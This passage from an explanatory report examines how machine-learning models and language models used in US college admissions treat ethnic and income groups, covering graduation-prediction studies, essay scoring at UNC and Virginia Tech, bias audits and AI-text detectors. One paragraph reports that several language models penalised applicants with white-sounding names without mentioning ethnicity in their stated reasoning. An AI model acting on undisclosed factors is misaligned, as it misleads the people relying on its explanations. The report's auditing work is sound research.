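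The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a college can't avoid the conflict by returning to human readers. But the theorem takes success rates as given. In admissions, nobody knows how often rejected applicants would have succeeded, and the success rate of admitted students depends partly on how well the college supports them.

Unequal error rates are also weaker evidence of unfair treatment than they appear, because they depend on who else is in the group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this argument about false positives among defendants, and it applies equally to false negatives among applicants. If the invented college recruited 80 more outstanding applicants from group B and the model selected all of them, group B's false negative rate would fall from 25% to 20%, even though the model would still miss the same 80 able applicants as before. The paper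 also argues that calibration doesn't prevent discrimination. A model could give everyone in group B a 40% chance and be perfectly calibrated, but a cutoff at 50% would then exclude the whole group, including its 320 able members.

### Graduates whom the models expected to fail

The most widely cited evidence on college students comes from *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024). They used a nationally representative federal study that began following tenth graders in 2002 and has records on 15,244 students. For those who attended a four-year college, they predicted whether each would earn at least a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. They used 27 features covering family background, grades, test scores and the student's high school.

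The researchers trained four common types of model: a single decision tree, a random forest (which averages many trees), a logistic regression and a support vector machine (which finds the boundary that best separates two classes). They trained each model on 80% of the students, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. All four were right about 77% of the time. This is a modest improvement over predicting that every student would earn a degree, which would have been right roughly 70% of the time. The table gives the random forest's results and the share of each group that earned a degree.

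| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree | 56% | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| Predicted to earn one | 60% | 61% | 84% | 89% |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

Among students who went on to graduate, the model was more than three times as likely to wrongly predict failure for a Hispanic student as for an Asian one. The gap between groups was even wider for the opposite error. Among students who never finished, the model had predicted that about two-thirds of the white students would graduate, but only a third of the Black students. AERA's press release *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024) mislabels the 33% and 28% rates of this second error for Black and Hispanic students as false negative rates, which makes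 the models look much harsher than they were. Results for Black and Hispanic students also varied more from one random split to the next, since the training data included fewer of them.

Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true among graduates but not when both kinds of error are counted. The rates in the table imply that the random forest was right about 75% of Black, 76% of Hispanic, 73% of white and 76% of Asian students. They also imply that 75% to 78% of its predictions of success were correct for Black, white and Asian students, and a somewhat higher share for Hispanic students. By Chouldechova's formula, a model whose predictions of success are equally reliable for two groups must have unequal error rates when 56% of one group and 72% of the other graduate.

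Of the students the random forest predicted would fail, about a quarter of the Black students and about half of the white students graduated. By that measure, the model was harsher on white students. The gap in false negative rates still harms able Black and Hispanic students if a college acts on the predictions, but it does not prove that the model assessed their records incorrectly.

### From graduation forecasts to a top pool

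This study provides only limited evidence about admissions filters. The students finished high school around 2004, and both grades and the mix of people applying to college have changed since. The models predicted graduation, so the results don't show how a filter trained on admissions decisions would behave. The models' inputs also included first-year college grades and credits earned (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025, *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*), which no admissions office has when it reads an application. A filter would have less information and would probably make more mistakes.

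Whether race was a feature also matters, because American colleges now use race-blind models. The article lists its features only in a supplement, but it describes one correction as altering the "other features in the model (not race/ethnicity)", which suggests that race was among them. Removing race might not change the results much, since Gándara and colleagues cite an earlier study of dropout prediction in which the gaps between groups largely persisted with or without race as a feature.

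The most important difference is the cutoff. The random forest predicted success for at least 60% of every group, while a top pool usually takes 20% of applicants. If 70% of a college's applicants would graduate, a 20% pool must leave out at least 71% of those who would, even with a perfect model. Because gaps between groups tend to widen as the cutoff rises, the gap in false negative rates at a selective college could be quite different from 19% versus 12%. Gándara and colleagues didn't test such a cutoff.

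Hutt, Gardner and colleagues came closer to the conditions of an admissions filter in *Evaluating fairness and generalizability in models predicting on-time graduation from college applications* by using 41,359 actual applications, including activities and work experience. Gándara and colleagues cite the study's caution that colleges should not use such models to decide whom to admit.

### Virginia's community colleges

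Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, found that the direction of the bias depended on the measure. They built two logistic regressions from the records of Virginia's community colleges. The first used 5.2 million course enrollments to predict whether a student would earn at least a C in a course. The second used data on about 386,000 students to predict whether they would earn a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model included race or postcode.

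Judged by error rates, the models looked too pessimistic about Black students, as in Gándara and colleagues' study. The course model correctly flagged 52% of the white students who went on to fail or withdraw, and the share was 15% higher for Black students. But Black students did worse than white students with similar predicted scores. Among the 30% of enrollments with the lowest predicted scores, 54% of white students passed the course, compared with 47% of Black students. The model was therefore too optimistic about Black students near the cutoff for getting help. If the colleges had offered tutoring to the tenth with the lowest scores, correcting this would have extended the offer to 23% more Black students and 14% fewer white students.

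For tutoring, this bias hurts Black students, because some miss out on help that white students with better prospects receive. For a filter, it would work in their favor. Bird and colleagues point out that if a college used the degree model to choose its most promising students, for an honors program for instance, it would choose Black students more often than their later results justified. Test scores also over-predict Black students' results.

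Adding race to the course model reduced the calibration problem without lowering accuracy, which fits the general argument for race-aware prediction. Adding it to the degree model made the problem slightly worse, and building separate degree models for Black and white students made it much worse for most cutoffs. These results differed even though the same researchers built both models from the same colleges' records, so a selective college can't safely assume that either result applies to its own model. In the published version, *Are algorithms biased in education?* (2025), the size of the bias still depended heavily on the cutoff. For degrees, it was more than five times as large for the bottom tenth of students as for the bottom half, while for courses it was larger for the bottom half.

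The bias was more than twice as large for students in their first term, who had no college grades for the models to use. Applicants have no college grades either, but they do have high-school records, which the Virginia data lacked. Bird and colleagues suggest that such records might reduce the bias. Training the models on equal numbers of Black and non-Black students didn't help much, so the cause seems to be too little information about each Black student rather than too few Black students in the data.

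### ACT's study of models without race

The company behind the ACT reached more reassuring conclusions. Sanchez (2025), in *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, studied 4,711 students from one southern state's class of 2021 who enrolled at ten public four-year colleges there. The models used high-school grades, ACT scores, sex, family income and facts about the high school to predict whether a student's first-year grades would average a C or better. Sanchez compared a logistic regression that included race, one that didn't, and a boosted-tree model without race that gave extra weight to underrepresented groups during training.

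| | Logistic, with race | Logistic, without race | Boosted trees, without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for all students | 82.9% | 83.2% | 83.0% |
| Correct for Black students | 69.4% | 69.4% | 67.6% |

Removing race did not reduce accuracy, and the boosted trees did no better than the simpler models. The test data included 173 Black students, so the difference between 69.4% and 67.6% is three students. All the models were much less accurate for Black students than for students overall.

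To judge fairness, Sanchez divided each group's result by white students' result and accepted any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, following a rule of thumb that federal regulators use for hiring. Every model passed on equal opportunity. Both logistic regressions narrowly passed on accuracy for Black students, but the boosted trees did not. Among students who would fail, the boosted trees and the regression with race wrongly predicted success less than 0.8 times as often for Black students as for white students. The regression without race passed that test.

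The models' pass on equal opportunity is weaker than it looks. They found about 97% of the students who earned a C or better, mainly because they predicted success for nearly everyone, which leaves little room for gaps between groups. The published rates imply that about 83% of the test students reached that average, so predicting success for all of them would have been as accurate as any of the models. The ratio also compares the share of successful students that a model found in each group, not the share it missed. If a model missed 1% of successful white students and 10% of successful Black students, the ratio would be 90/99, or 0.91, and the model would pass despite missing Black students at ten times the rate. The random forest in Gándara and colleagues' study would also pass, since 81% divided by 88% is 0.92. The two studies therefore disagree on false negatives partly because they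 used different measures.

Sanchez found that the model using ACT scores without high-school grades was the fairest across groups and the model using only grades was the least fair, though the report recommends using both. That recommendation benefits the company that sells the test, but other evidence on selective colleges also favors keeping scores. However, a C average is a low standard, and a model that predicts it well might be nearly useless for choosing among applicants who would almost all meet it.

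### Attempts to correct the errors

Gándara and colleagues also tested four ways of making their models fairer. All four need students' race during training. Two of them change the data before the model learns from it:

- Reweighting gives more influence to successful students from groups with lower graduation rates. It barely helped, which suggests that a shortage of such examples was not the main cause of the unequal errors.
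- A "disparate impact remover" adjusts other features, such as native language and family composition, until they reveal less about race. It reduced the gaps, especially for Black students, but did not equalize predicted success across the separate groups.

The other two methods change how the model is trained. *Exponentiated gradient reduction* repeatedly reweights the examples until the model meets a fairness constraint. It worked best overall, improving all four fairness measures in the study, though it helped Hispanic students more than Black students. A *meta fair classifier*, a second model that corrects the first, narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in predicted success. None of the four methods eliminated the gaps.

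Three of the methods lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The meta fair classifier apparently raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is hard to believe, because a fairness constraint normally lowers accuracy and the classifier had no new information about the students. Gándara and Anahideh report that methods applied during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. This result may not carry over to admissions. A model can achieve it simply by predicting success for more people, but a filter that selects a pool of fixed size can't, because every applicant it adds pushes another out.

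A college that buys its model from a company may be unable to retrain it and can only adjust the scores it receives. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests six corrections of this kind on a model that predicts which students will finish their programs, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The corrections moved errors from group to group without consistently reducing them. Two of them favored groups that were already doing well because, as implemented in the study, they treated small groups as disadvantaged whether or not they were. A college's fairness figures can therefore improve while the students affected are no better off. The study covers one college and simulates the restrictions that a vendor's contract would impose, so it is more a warning about such corrections than an estimate of how often they fail.

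Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, applied a correction to 26,243 undergraduate applications to the computer science department at the University of California, Irvine, from 2018 to 2024, and to a smaller set from 2021. One network was trained to predict the final score that readers gave an application. A second network was trained to predict, from the first one's output, whether the applicant came from a low-income family or was in the first generation to attend college. Training penalized the first network whenever the second predicted well, and raised the penalty when the two groups' selection rates were far apart.

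The best version of the model predicted readers' scores correctly 82.5% of the time, and one group's selection rate was more than 99% of the other's for both income and first-generation status. By the paper's definitions, a ratio of 99.7% allows a difference of at most 0.3 percentage points between the groups' selection rates, but the paper reports 3.7 for the same model. The paper also compares the model only with other corrected models, so it doesn't show how much the correction reduced accuracy.

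When success rates differ between groups, any method that selects the groups at equal rates must make some errors. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague cite a proof that the average error must be at least half the gap in success rates. Even with perfect predictions, the invented college would have to select 400 people from each group to equalize the rates. It would turn away 80 people from group A who would succeed and accept 80 from group B who would not, which is 160 mistakes among 1,600 applicants, or 10%.

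The Irvine correction doesn't use race, which makes it easier to defend legally than one that does. Because Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to come from poorer families, the correction would probably raise their selection rates somewhat, but the paper reports no results by ethnic group.

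## Essays scored by machine

The Irvine model predicted the score that readers gave to a whole application. At least two large public universities use other software that scores only the essays. Essay scoring could affect ethnic groups differently, because the way people write depends partly on their family, their schooling and their first language.

### From counted features to a rubric

Older essay-scoring software counts features such as long words, commas and spelling mistakes, without trying to interpret what the essay means. A regression on essays that people have already scored determines how much each count adds or subtracts. Suppose, with invented weights, that the average score is 2.5 out of four, and the formula adds 0.3 for each standard deviation above average in long words and subtracts 0.4 for each standard deviation above average in mistakes. An essay one standard deviation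 above average in long words and half of one above average in mistakes would score 2.5 + 0.3 − 0.2, or 2.6. Such formulas can agree with human scorers quite well, since people who write well tend to use longer words and make fewer mistakes, but a dull essay full of long words will also score well.

Language models can score essays in two ways. Developers can train one on essays with human scores until it reproduces those scores, much as GRADE learned from past admissions decisions. Or they can give a general-purpose model the question, the essay and a *rubric*, which describes what an essay needs for each score, and ask it to grade the essay. The second method doesn't directly copy a particular panel's habits, but its standard for good writing comes from the text the model was trained on, and a new model or a reworded rubric may change the scores. Developers usually check the results against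 human scores, so the models are still judged by how well they agree with past readers.

### North Carolina's writing score

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has scored essays by machine since 2019. *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Daily Tar Heel, draws on the university's contract with Measurement Incorporated. The company's program, Project Essay Grade, was trained on essays scored by the admissions office's strongest evaluators. It gives each essay one to four points for mechanics, complexity and grammar, and does not score the content. The university removes identifying information before sending the essays to the company.

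Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrollment, told the newspaper that the software lets evaluators concentrate on what applicants have to say and makes the scoring more consistent. She said that the office does not use the score to cut applicants in a first round, and that evaluators can override it. The score's effect on applicants therefore depends on how often evaluators override it, and she gave no figure for that. EdScoop's *UNC uses AI to auto-score enrollment application essays* reports that the university's media office also pointed out that the university has no legal obligation to require or read essays.

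After applications had risen 57% in five cycles, the university budgeted at most $53,000 for the program in 2024–25, less than half a percent of the admissions office's spending. Other colleges could easily afford something similar.

### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech asks applicants for four essays of up to 120 words each, intended to show whether they suit the university's mission of service. Two people used to score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. In 2025 a language model replaced one of the two, and another person now reads the essay if the scores differ by more than two points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* describe the model's job as confirming the human score, and admissions staff still make every decision.

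Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, described the system in a Forbes interview that COWC reprinted. A team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist at the university, spent three years comparing methods, including models trained to predict past essay scores. It chose three language models that each score the answer, and the majority score counts, so 8, 8 and 7 would give 8. Espinoza did not explain how the system handles three different scores, which could easily occur on a 12-point scale. The models receive only the question and the answer, without identifying details, and run on the university's own computers. The change could save up to half the hours that people spend on the essays, mostly for the 200 to 300 faculty and staff the university recruits each year as volunteer second readers.

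Espinoza said that the vote gave the lowest bias and the least disagreement with human readers. A system that agrees closely with human readers would also reproduce any bias in their scores, as happened at St George's. The comparison with the old system is still fair to Virginia Tech, because the second human reader was also biased, and nobody could test a few hundred volunteers as thoroughly as one model.

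The gap rule catches occasional odd scores better than it catches a consistent bias against one group. Suppose that the human and machine scores agree on average and that their difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 10% of essays then have a large enough gap to go to another person, half because the first reader was more generous than the machine and half because the first reader was harsher. Now suppose that the machine scores one ethnic group's essays a point too low. For this group, 16% of essays go to another person because the first reader was more generous, and only 1% because the first reader was harsher. Even if the machine's score never counts directly, this group's harsh first scores are rarely checked, while its generous ones are checked about three times as often as they would be without the bias. Virginia Tech could detect this by comparing how often the machine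 scores below the first reader for each group.

The university says its researchers tested the system for accuracy and fairness, and Espinoza promised research papers. The university does not appear to have published any results since the 2025–26 cycle. Other colleges may be waiting for them. Espinoza said in Fortune (2025) that several had contacted him, interested in the technology but wary of a backlash.

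### What an essay reveals about its writer

Colleges often treat essays as a counterweight to test scores. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* (Alvero, Giebel and colleagues, 2021) tests how different the two are. The study analyzed 238,892 essays from a random sample of 59,723 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. Software measured content by grouping words that tend to appear together into 70 topics, and style by counting 89 features, such as commas, pronouns and long words. The table shows how much of the variation in family income and SAT scores each measure explained among applicants whose essays the model had not seen.

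| | Family income | SAT score |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 12% | |
| Essay content | 16% | 49% |
| Essay style | 13% | 44% |
| Content and style together | 17% | 53% |

The content and style of essays are strongly linked to applicants' SAT scores. With no information about applicants, a guess at their scores would typically be wrong by about 174 points, and knowing the topics of their essays cuts that to 125. Content and style still predicted scores among applicants with similar incomes, so income doesn't fully explain the link. Essays are much less strongly linked to income itself. The correlation is about 0.4, which is easy to see across 60,000 applicants but nearly useless for guessing one family's income. It is still slightly stronger than the link between income and the SAT, which critics attack for favoring the rich.

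Applicants with high scores tended to write about seeking answers or human nature, while those with low scores tended to write about time management or family relationships. High scorers also tended to use more commas and longer words. One topic consisted of words such as "Shanghai" and "WeChat", so an essay can reveal cultural background as well as class.

A college that drops the SAT and relies more on essays may therefore keep much of the advantage it meant to remove. How much it keeps depends on what the scorer rewards, which Alvero and colleagues could not study because they had no essay ratings or admissions decisions. A formula that adds points for commas and long words would probably favor richer applicants. A formula based on readability might favor them less, since five standard readability measures were only weakly related to SAT scores. The study reports no results by race, so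 it bears on ethnic groups only through income and test scores.

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective university from 2019–20 to 2023–24. At the start, applicants with fee waivers used shorter words and simpler sentences than the others. By 2024, the first full cycle after ChatGPT's release, the two groups' essays were similar on these measures. Style is probably a weaker sign of class than it was, so scoring essays on it is less unfair but also less informative.

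### Adding essays to a ranking model

If essays carry so much information, they might restore some of what a model loses when a college removes race from it. Lee, Thymes and colleagues tested this in *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing* (2023), using 14,915 applications to a selective university in 2022–23. They trained boosted decision trees to predict admission, with and without race and sex, and added different texts as word counts and topics. The table shows the make-up of the highest-scored 10% (298 people).

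| | Women | URM | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race and sex, no text | 46.8% | 64.2% | 29.1% |
| Without race and sex, no text | 45.8% | 16.1% | 19.1% |
| Without, plus personal essay | 41.8% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Without, plus the university's own essay questions | 41.5% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Without, plus recommendation letters | 57.5% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Without, plus all texts | 48.1% | 21.4% | 18.7% |

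Adding all the texts together raised the share of underrepresented minorities from 16.1% to 21.4%. The increase is about 16 people, which could be due to chance, and it makes up for little of the fall from 64.2%. The researchers conclude that text helps with gender diversity, but their table shows that the gain came from the recommendation letters, presumably because teachers' pronouns reveal the applicant's gender. The share of women fell when either kind of essay was used alone.

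The university's own questions improved the ranking most, perhaps because one of them invited applicants to discuss their identity. An essay about identity can be a proxy for race, and applicants have had more reason to write one since the 2023 ruling. The researchers acknowledge that counting words is a crude way to analyze essays. A current language model would extract far more from the same essays, including clues to an applicant's ethnicity. Whether that helped or harmed a group would depend on the decisions or rubric the model followed.

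### Tests with invented applicants

Researchers can test how a language model treats different groups by giving it invented applications that differ in one respect. The largest such test on admissions, *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025), used 30,000 invented profiles in which grades, SAT scores, activities and signs of family income were related to one another roughly as they are among real applicants. Four open models (Qwen 2, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) acted as admissions committees at 60 real colleges and answered about five million prompts.

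The models preferred poorer applicants over richer ones with the same academic record. When the prompt gave only a college's broad selectivity, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87, depending on the model. A model that admits 20% of applicants without a waiver would admit between 32% and 59% of similar applicants with one. Being the first in the family to attend college had a similar effect. Postcode and type of school had much smaller effects, which slightly favored better-off applicants. This analysis leaves out Llama, which rejected nearly everyone until the researchers asked it to explain its decisions. Mistral admitted more than 40% of applicants even to colleges that accept under 15%. Asking for explanations generally weakened the preference for poorer applicants but did not remove it.

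These results are weak evidence about the systems now in use. The models date from 2024 and were small even then. The profiles contained no essays and no race, but they listed fee waivers, which Virginia Tech's model presumably cannot see. Language models also don't always favor poorer applicants. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower marks when the prompt mentioned that a student came from a poor family.

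In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models from 2025 the records and personal statements of 1,500 invented university applicants. Each model judged pairs of applications that differed in only one attribute, such as whether the name sounded white. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, admitted applicants with white-sounding names 3 to 6 percentage points less often, without citing ethnicity in their written reasoning. A fifth, Grok 4.1 Fast, openly counted diversity in an applicant's favor. The study looked for influences that models don't mention, and it didn't test every attribute on every model, so it isn't a complete measure of racial preference.

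In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) found almost no ethnic preference in the choices of 20 models. The models chose between two people in 12 situations where being chosen was desirable, including one where they compared application letters to an elite university. Rozado ran each choice twice, swapping the ethnic labels and names. Overall, the models chose white candidates very slightly less often, but the difference vanished when Rozado removed the labels and left only the names. The order of the two candidates had a larger effect. In a companion experiment on gender, models picked the first candidate 57% of the time, and the ethnicity experiment showed a similar effect.

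The two studies' results may differ because one asked for a yes or no on each applicant and the other for a choice between two. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes a test by Vohra and Ravikiran that compared such formats in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect of applicants' names, but switching between rating and ranking changed results about as much as the demographic differences did. A college therefore can't rely on a published test of its model and has to test the model with its own prompt.

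Removing an applicant's name is easier than disguising their prose. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research in which models made racist judgments from dialect alone, and other research in which they could infer demographic identity from résumés without names. The nearest evidence on essay scores is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), which used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. A language model trained to score the essays was accurate overall, but among essays that human raters had put in the same proficiency band, it gave systematically higher scores to speakers of some first languages than others. Because there were only three bands, the differences could reflect real variation in English within each band. The study could not distinguish this from bias, and doing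 so would require finer human scores or a second rating.

### Essays that may be AI-written

Some software tries to determine whether the applicant wrote the essay. One common method measures how predictable each word is from the words before it and how much the sentences vary in length and structure. Machine text tends to be more predictable and more uniform. The writing of someone with a limited English vocabulary probably is too, which is the main reason to expect detectors to wrongly flag essays from some groups more often than others.

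*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026) is a rare study of real applications. It used GPTZero, a commercial detector, on 6,000 essays sent to one American medical school. Among 1,000 personal statements from 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed, GPTZero gave 2.7% a better than even chance of involving AI. Those were almost certainly false alarms. In 2023–24 the share was 12.3%. If the detector still wrongly flagged 2.7% of honest essays, about one flagged essay in five was a mistake. Among 12,000 applicants who all wrote their own essays, the same error rate would put more than 300 under suspicion.

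Applicants who needed a visa got lower "human" scores than US citizens with similar records. The difference was no longer reliable among applicants who had written all three essays. Because this analysis used only the 2023–24 essays, it cannot show whether these applicants used AI more or the detector mistook their English for AI writing. Comparing the two groups' essays from before ChatGPT would be a better test. The study did not examine race. Its researchers advise against using detectors on individual applications.

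Even without a detector, readers may penalize essays that sound like AI. Lee, Borchers and colleagues estimated that in 2023–24 about 10% of the text in fee-waiver applicants' essays was AI-generated, compared with 8% for others. Applicants with a waiver whose essays were estimated to be 13% AI-generated had 22% lower odds of being admitted or waitlisted than similar applicants who showed no sign of using AI. For applicants without a waiver, the odds were 11% lower. The difference between the two groups is statistically uncertain and could be much smaller. Readers may have judged AI-sounding prose more harshly in a poor applicant's file, or poorer applicants who relied heavily on AI may have had weaker applications in ways the data did not record.

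In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income and first-generation applicants, wants colleges to publish their policies and procedures for detecting AI. Applicants who know that a college uses a detector can at least keep their drafts, but they won't know to show them if the college never tells them they were flagged.

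## From score to admission decision

A biased score harms an applicant only if somebody acts on it. If software rates one ethnic group's essays a point too low and the college stops reading applications below a cutoff, some applicants in that group lose their chance of admission. Most colleges that use scores fall somewhere between ignoring them and applying a cutoff. How much a group is harmed then depends on how staff use the scores, which few outsiders have studied.

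### One biased score, several uses

Suppose a college has 100 places and its staff, reading every file with equal care, would find 160 applicants good enough to admit, 40 from group A and 120 from group B. The college uses a filter that underrates group A, and the filter's top pool includes 90 of group B's 120 good applicants but only 20 of group A's 40. The table shows how many places each group would get on average.

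| Use of the score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None: staff read every file, then choose among all 160 | 25 | 75 |
| Hard cut: staff read only the top pool | 18 | 82 |
| Reading order: staff start with the top pool and admit good applicants until the places run out | 18 | 82 |
| Reading order, with 30 places held back for the lower pools | 25 | 75 |
| Displayed score: staff read every file, but turn down one in five good applicants from outside the top pool | 24 | 76 |

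The hard cut and the reading order produce the same class. The top pool contains 110 good applicants for 100 places, so staff who admit people as they read fill the class before opening any other file. This happens even though they judge every file they open fairly and the college has no cutoff. With 130 places, staff would have to open more files, but group A would still get only 28 places instead of 32 or 33. The loss disappears if staff read every file before making any final decisions. The displayed score does little harm here only because the example assumes that staff mostly ignore it.

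After talking to admissions staff at the engineering-focused university, Lee, Harvey and colleagues assumed that officers add good applicants to the class as they read, so the class can fill up before they reach an equally good applicant further down the list. They could not measure how often this happens. At the university in the 2023 study, about one in six admitted students came from below the first pool, so staff read well beyond it.

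### A coin flip between two models

Real admissions decisions are a better test of how staff use a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 regular-round applications at a highly selective American university in 2021–22. Hansol Lee also led the 2023 study, and the university is the one where Lee, Harvey and colleagues worked. Its admissions office had lost its old sorting method when it went test-optional, and it showed officers a machine-learned score from 1 to 10 beside each application. Officers could use the score to choose which files to read early or to revisit files they might have neglected. The score did not automatically admit, reject or reroute anyone.

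The researchers wanted to know whether a higher score raises an applicant's chance of admission. They could not ethically show officers scores they knew were too low, so they relied on the fact that two equally good models often disagree about the same person. They trained one model on the 2020–21 season and another on both 2019–20 and 2020–21. Both used the same features, including race, which was still lawful at the time, and neither used SAT or ACT scores.

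On applications kept out of training, the two models ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 87% and 88% of the time, a measure called the *area under the curve* (AUC). Guessing would score 50%. The models still put 73.2% of the applicants in the experiment in different deciles, and these applicants' scores were two deciles apart on average. Officers saw one model's score for each application, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it.

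The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted 4.4% of the applicants whose higher score they saw and 4.0% of those whose lower score they saw. The difference is 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five.

| | Applicants with two different scores | Effect of showing the higher score (percentage points) | Standard error |
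|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14,305 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| URM | 1,740 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| Not URM | 12,565 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| First-generation | 2,342 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| International | 3,540 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Women | 4,210 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Men | 10,095 | 0.57 | 0.36 |

The estimate for URM applicants is six times as large as the one for everyone else, but it is based on far fewer people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.9 points to a gain of about 4.0. The gap between the two estimates is 1.3 points with a standard error of about 1.3, so the experiment does not show whether officers relied on the score more for URM applicants. Lee, Alvero and colleagues give no separate results for Black, Hispanic or Asian American applicants.

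### How much influence the experiment leaves possible

The 95% interval for the effect on all applicants runs from −0.2 to about 1.1 percentage points. Lee, Alvero and colleagues conclude that it excludes effects much larger than one point. Here, a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 4% to 5%, an increase of a quarter, though it would be trivial at a college that admits half its applicants. If the true effect is the estimated 0.42 points, about 30 of the roughly 7,150 applicants whose lower score was displayed would have been admitted had the higher one been shown. An experiment of this size would detect an effect that small only about one time in four.

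If officers followed the scores, the effect of the displayed score should grow as the two scores move further apart, but it does not grow steadily. Where the scores differed by three deciles, officers admitted about 4.0% of applicants shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower. Where they differed by five, the result reversed, with 0.4% admitted on the higher score and 4.7% on the lower. Only 462 applicants had scores five deciles apart, and a low score is unlikely to have helped them, so chance probably explains much of the reversal. (The paper prints some of these differences with the wrong sign, but its admission rates are clear.) Among applicants whom at least one model placed in the top two deciles, about 9% were admitted, and the average effect was also too small to distinguish from zero.

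Every applicant in the experiment had a score, so the experiment cannot show how introducing scores affected any group. It also cannot show why officers reacted so little. They may have ignored the score, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The second possibility is more worrying for a group that a model underrates by four or five deciles.

The paper treats the scores as meaningful inputs to decisions because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. This pattern would appear even if no officer had looked at the scores, since the models are built to predict officers' decisions.

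The race-aware models also placed URM applicants high, at 7.4 and 7.9 on average, compared with 5.2 and 5.1 for other applicants. A race-blind model would lower many URM applicants' scores at once. The experiment did not test this, because it mostly moved individual scores up or down by a decile or two. It is good evidence that officers at this university did not mechanically follow a displayed score, but it provides little evidence about colleges where the score determines which files staff open.

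### What other officials do with scores

Colleges that use scores usually point out that people make the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues review research, most of it from courts and child welfare agencies, on whether human oversight corrects a model's errors. The findings vary a lot.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores the risk to children reported to the child welfare office. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' judgment reduced the gap in how often the office took up reports about Black and white children from 20% under the model alone to 9%. These workers had information that the model lacked, as admissions officers do when they read recommendation letters.

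Under Kentucky's bail reform, the state used a risk score to set a recommended decision for each defendant. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation with harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores influenced sentences, but judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomized trial of a pretrial risk assessment and found that giving it to judges changed their decisions little.

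Admissions officers who can override a score can remove its bias or add their own. A college can find out which by recording overrides and comparing them across groups. In a laboratory study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, which suggests that overrides are least dependable when applicants most need them.

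### How much of a place in the top pool is luck

If a college uses the score as a cutoff, any disagreement between equally good models changes whose applications get read. Lee, Harvey and colleagues measured this disagreement by training their race-aware model 1,000 times. Each time, they drew a new training set at random from the same past applications, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then checked whether each model ranked each of the 15,540 new applicants in the top 20%.

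Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the probability that two of these versions, picked at random, agree on whether an applicant belongs in the top pool:

sc = 1 − (2 × M₀ × M₁) / (M × (M − 1))

Here M is the number of versions, M₁ the number that put the applicant in the top pool and M₀ the number that leave her out. If 900 of 1,000 versions put Joan in, then 90,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs give different results for her, and her self-consistency is 0.82. If the versions split evenly, it is about 0.5, the lowest possible value. The researchers counted a result as consistent at 0.95 or above, which requires about 975 of the 1,000 versions to give the same result.

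| | Model with race | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top pool | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Inconsistent | 31% | 42% |

The top pool always holds 20% of applicants. With race in the model, at most 45% of the pool's places went to applicants whom nearly every version of the model would have chosen, and other versions could easily have given the remaining places to someone else. Without race, such applicants filled only about a quarter of the pool. Joan is 500 places inside the cutoff in a pool of 2,400, but a model trained on a different draw of the same past files might well have left her out.

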